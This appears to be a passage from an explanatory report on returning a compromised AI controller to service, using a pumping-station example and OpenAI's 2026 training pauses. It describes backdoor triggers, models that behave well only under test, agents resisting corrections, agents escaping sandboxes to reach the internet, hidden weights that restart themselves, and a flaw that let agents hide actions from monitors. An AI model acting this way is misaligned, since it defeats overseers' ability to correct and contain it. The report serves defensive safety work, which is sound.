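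Some devices prevent such mistakes by storing the lowest firmware version they will accept and rejecting anything older. This stops an attacker from reinstalling vulnerable firmware. It can also stop the owner from going back to the last version that worked, so the company needs to know before an emergency which of its machines enforce this rule.

Restoring an older version of an AI system can also undo fixes. Last year's model may be more vulnerable to planted instructions if the supplier has since trained newer versions to resist them, and last year's harness may lack a limit that engineers have since added in response to a mistake. The company could run the old weights with the newest patched harness, but the old model may mishandle new tool names or settings whose meaning has changed, so the company has to test the exact combination it will run.

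Matsuoka warns that if an agent's accounts can alter the backups, rolling back may restore a dormant implant or fail entirely. The controller should therefore have no account that can change or delete its own checkpoints.

### Returning the controller to service

A cautious return gives the controller a little more power at each step and requires some evidence before the next. At the pumping station, it could go as follows:

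1. Find the cause. The company can explain all three of the controller's unexpected actions at 2.40, including the changed threshold in the alarm unit.
2. Close the flaw. A technician patches the software or replaces the sensor, then checks that the original method no longer works.
3. Replace the credentials. The old ones fail on every server that used to accept them.
4. Try the controller in a sandbox. It receives the readings from the night of the incident, along with many others, while simulated pumps respond to its commands.
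5. Give it limited powers. It runs one pump while the tank is between 2 and 4 metres, and the fallback controller takes over outside that range.
6. Return its full powers. Monthly retraining stays off for a while longer.

Replacing the credentials before closing the flaw could let an intruder steal the new ones. Retraining comes last because every earlier test examined a fixed set of weights, which further learning would change. Chen and colleagues also want tests after learning resumes, because tests that measure only whether a defence blocked an attack cannot show whether the underlying cause was repaired.

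The first step may fail, leaving nobody able to explain why the controller closed the outlet valve. The company could then install a different model or keep the old one on limited powers for much longer. It would be a mistake to treat a patched flaw as the cause merely because it was the only one found.

Limited powers can have several levels. Sahoo's framework has five, which it uses mainly to restrict an agent as control weakens, but the same levels could serve for a return:

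| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Safe state | Follow predefined safe behaviour, with no actions of its own |
| Minimal | Act only with explicit approval for each action |
| Restricted | Take reversible actions |
| Elevated monitoring | Work normally, with more frequent checks |
| Normal | Work normally, with routine checks |

Under Sahoo's rule, the lowest of six control measures determines an agent's operating level. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on five measures and 0.3 on how well it responds to corrections. Its average of 0.84 would be enough for normal operation, but it stays at the minimal level because of the 0.3. This seems right for a system that has just been restored after a compromise, because reporting its state on time does not make up for ignoring corrections.

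"Reversible" needs a careful definition. The controller can undo a change to the alarm threshold in a second, but the tank may overflow while the wrong threshold is set. The company should decide, for each action, at which levels the controller may take it.

### What tests can miss

Some faults are too rare for a short trial to catch reliably. If a fault appears on one night in 400, the company would have to watch for about 1,200 nights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the supplier ran the restored model in shadow mode at all 400 stations, three nights would be enough, provided the stations met the triggering conditions independently. But if the trigger were an electricity price that all the stations pay on the same night, the company would learn little more from 400 stations than from one.

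Replaying the past 14 months of readings takes only hours, but it cannot reveal behaviour triggered by a combination of conditions that has never occurred. If the controller has only a few numerical inputs, the company can test every combination. Fifty tank levels, 50 electricity prices, 24 hours of the day and two pump states make 120,000 cases, which take just over three hours at ten a second. The company cannot test every possible input to an agent that reads free text.

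A system may also behave differently in a test even without any attempt to deceive. Matsuoka lists tool descriptions, permissions and signs of deployment among the possible triggers for a backdoor, so a sandbox with different tool names or fewer permissions may leave out the trigger. He concludes that tests in a chat interface cannot certify how a model will behave in another harness. For the trial, the company should use the station's own harness, with the same tool names and apparent permissions, and simulate only the equipment.

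The difficulty of the tasks also matters, as the unsolved problems in OpenAI's hacking test showed. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the unauthorised message board as they did more reasoning. A short trial with solvable problems might have found very little wrong with them.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the restored controller is still compromised. A sound controller always passes the trial. If a compromised one passes half the time, a pass lowers that chance to 18 per cent. If a compromised one passes 95 per cent of the time because it behaves well under test conditions, a pass lowers it only to 29 per cent. Repeating the trial may not help, because whatever hid the fault the first time may hide it every time. A failed trial is strong evidence of compromise in either case.

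Operators can keep testing the controller after it returns to work. Sahoo proposes *control probes*, small and harmless corrections that look to the controller like routine orders. The operator compares the resulting change with the change ordered. If the operator orders a 10 per cent cut in pump speed and the controller reduces it by only 4 per cent, the ratio is 0.4, below the 0.6 that Sahoo requires for moderate corrections. Probes avoid an artificial test setting, but they provide little evidence about large corrections, because a controller that accepts a slower pump speed every day might still resist an order to stop.

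No test can rule out every hidden fault, so the tank's safety must also depend partly on limits to the controller's powers. The decision module and the fallback controller protect the tank even if the trial missed a fault. They can stay in place permanently, even after the controller regains its full powers.

### The costs of waiting

The water company may have to wait weeks for this evidence. Gruetzemacher argues for removing a threat before relaxing containment because a contained system may still be running, or may start again by default when power and networks return. He describes an AI system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, together with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions end.

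Nobody has reported such a case, but a much simpler version is ordinary. An agent schedules a job to send data to an outside server, the job fails while the network is down, and it retries until the network comes back.

Gruetzemacher also recognises that containment does more damage the longer it lasts. In the catastrophes he considers, several days without digital networks could disrupt supply chains across whole countries. He doubts that anyone would accept permanent restrictions, although they would be the surest way to keep the threat contained. He allows recovery to begin while the threat is contained but not eliminated, although he expects it to be harder then. Starting recovery at that stage is easy for the pumping station because the fallback controller supplies the town while the AI controller stays disconnected.

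How long to wait should depend on what waiting costs. Suppose the repaired controller has a 30 per cent chance of still being compromised, and investigation halves that chance every five days. Returning a compromised controller to service costs $200,000, as before. If running on the fallback controller costs an extra $1,000 a day, the best time to return the AI controller is after about 15 days, at an expected total cost of $22,500. Returning it at once would have an expected cost of $60,000.

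If the fallback costs $5,000 a day, the best wait is under four days and the expected total cost is about $54,000. Above roughly $8,300 a day, waiting is not worthwhile at all. A good fallback controller therefore protects the town and gives the investigators time to finish. These figures assume that the investigation is making steady progress. If it has stalled, waiting another week costs the same but brings no benefit.

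### How OpenAI resumed its paused work

OpenAI paused some of its research after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and again in September. The pauses involved *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model earns rewards for its results) and the use of models in research.

| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately |
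| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Hardened and attacked its own research environments, and extended its monitoring |
| 11 days, ending on 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Barred internet access, had AI agents try to escape, and fixed the flaws they found |

After the July incident, OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether it could resume, according to its incident report. Each workload had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. The hacking test behind the attack stayed off, and even less risky security tests were not automatically allowed to restart.

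By 18 August, OpenAI had resumed only some of its work. It required its strictest safeguards for all work related to hacking and for Astra, then an unreleased model with possibly critical hacking ability. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety research would move first. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Similarly, in the fifth step at the pumping station, the controller has to manage one pump before it gets two.

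OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training but did not say how strong, so outsiders could not check whether a model had met the standard. The security requirements were more specific. Breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

In September, a research model reached the internet anyway through a configuration error. That counts against the claim that a restored system will not fail in the same way again. It is not quite a fair test of the new design, though, because in August OpenAI had said only that it had started to implement the requirements.

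OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company attributed the restart to security testing, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems. Its agents had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, and had used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company used its strongest models for these attempts.

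This test was more demanding than the one after the July rebuild, because OpenAI looked for ways out of the sandbox before it restarted the training. But it mainly tested the containment. A better sandbox does not remove a model's tendency to try to escape, and the sandbox may have a flaw that nobody has found.

Two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. OpenAI has said what kinds of flaws its agents found, but this estimate can't be calculated from a list of kinds.

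OpenAI's conclusion is also fairly narrow. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, the company says that none of the routes its agents found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes or routes that the monitors would detect, so safety still depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs.
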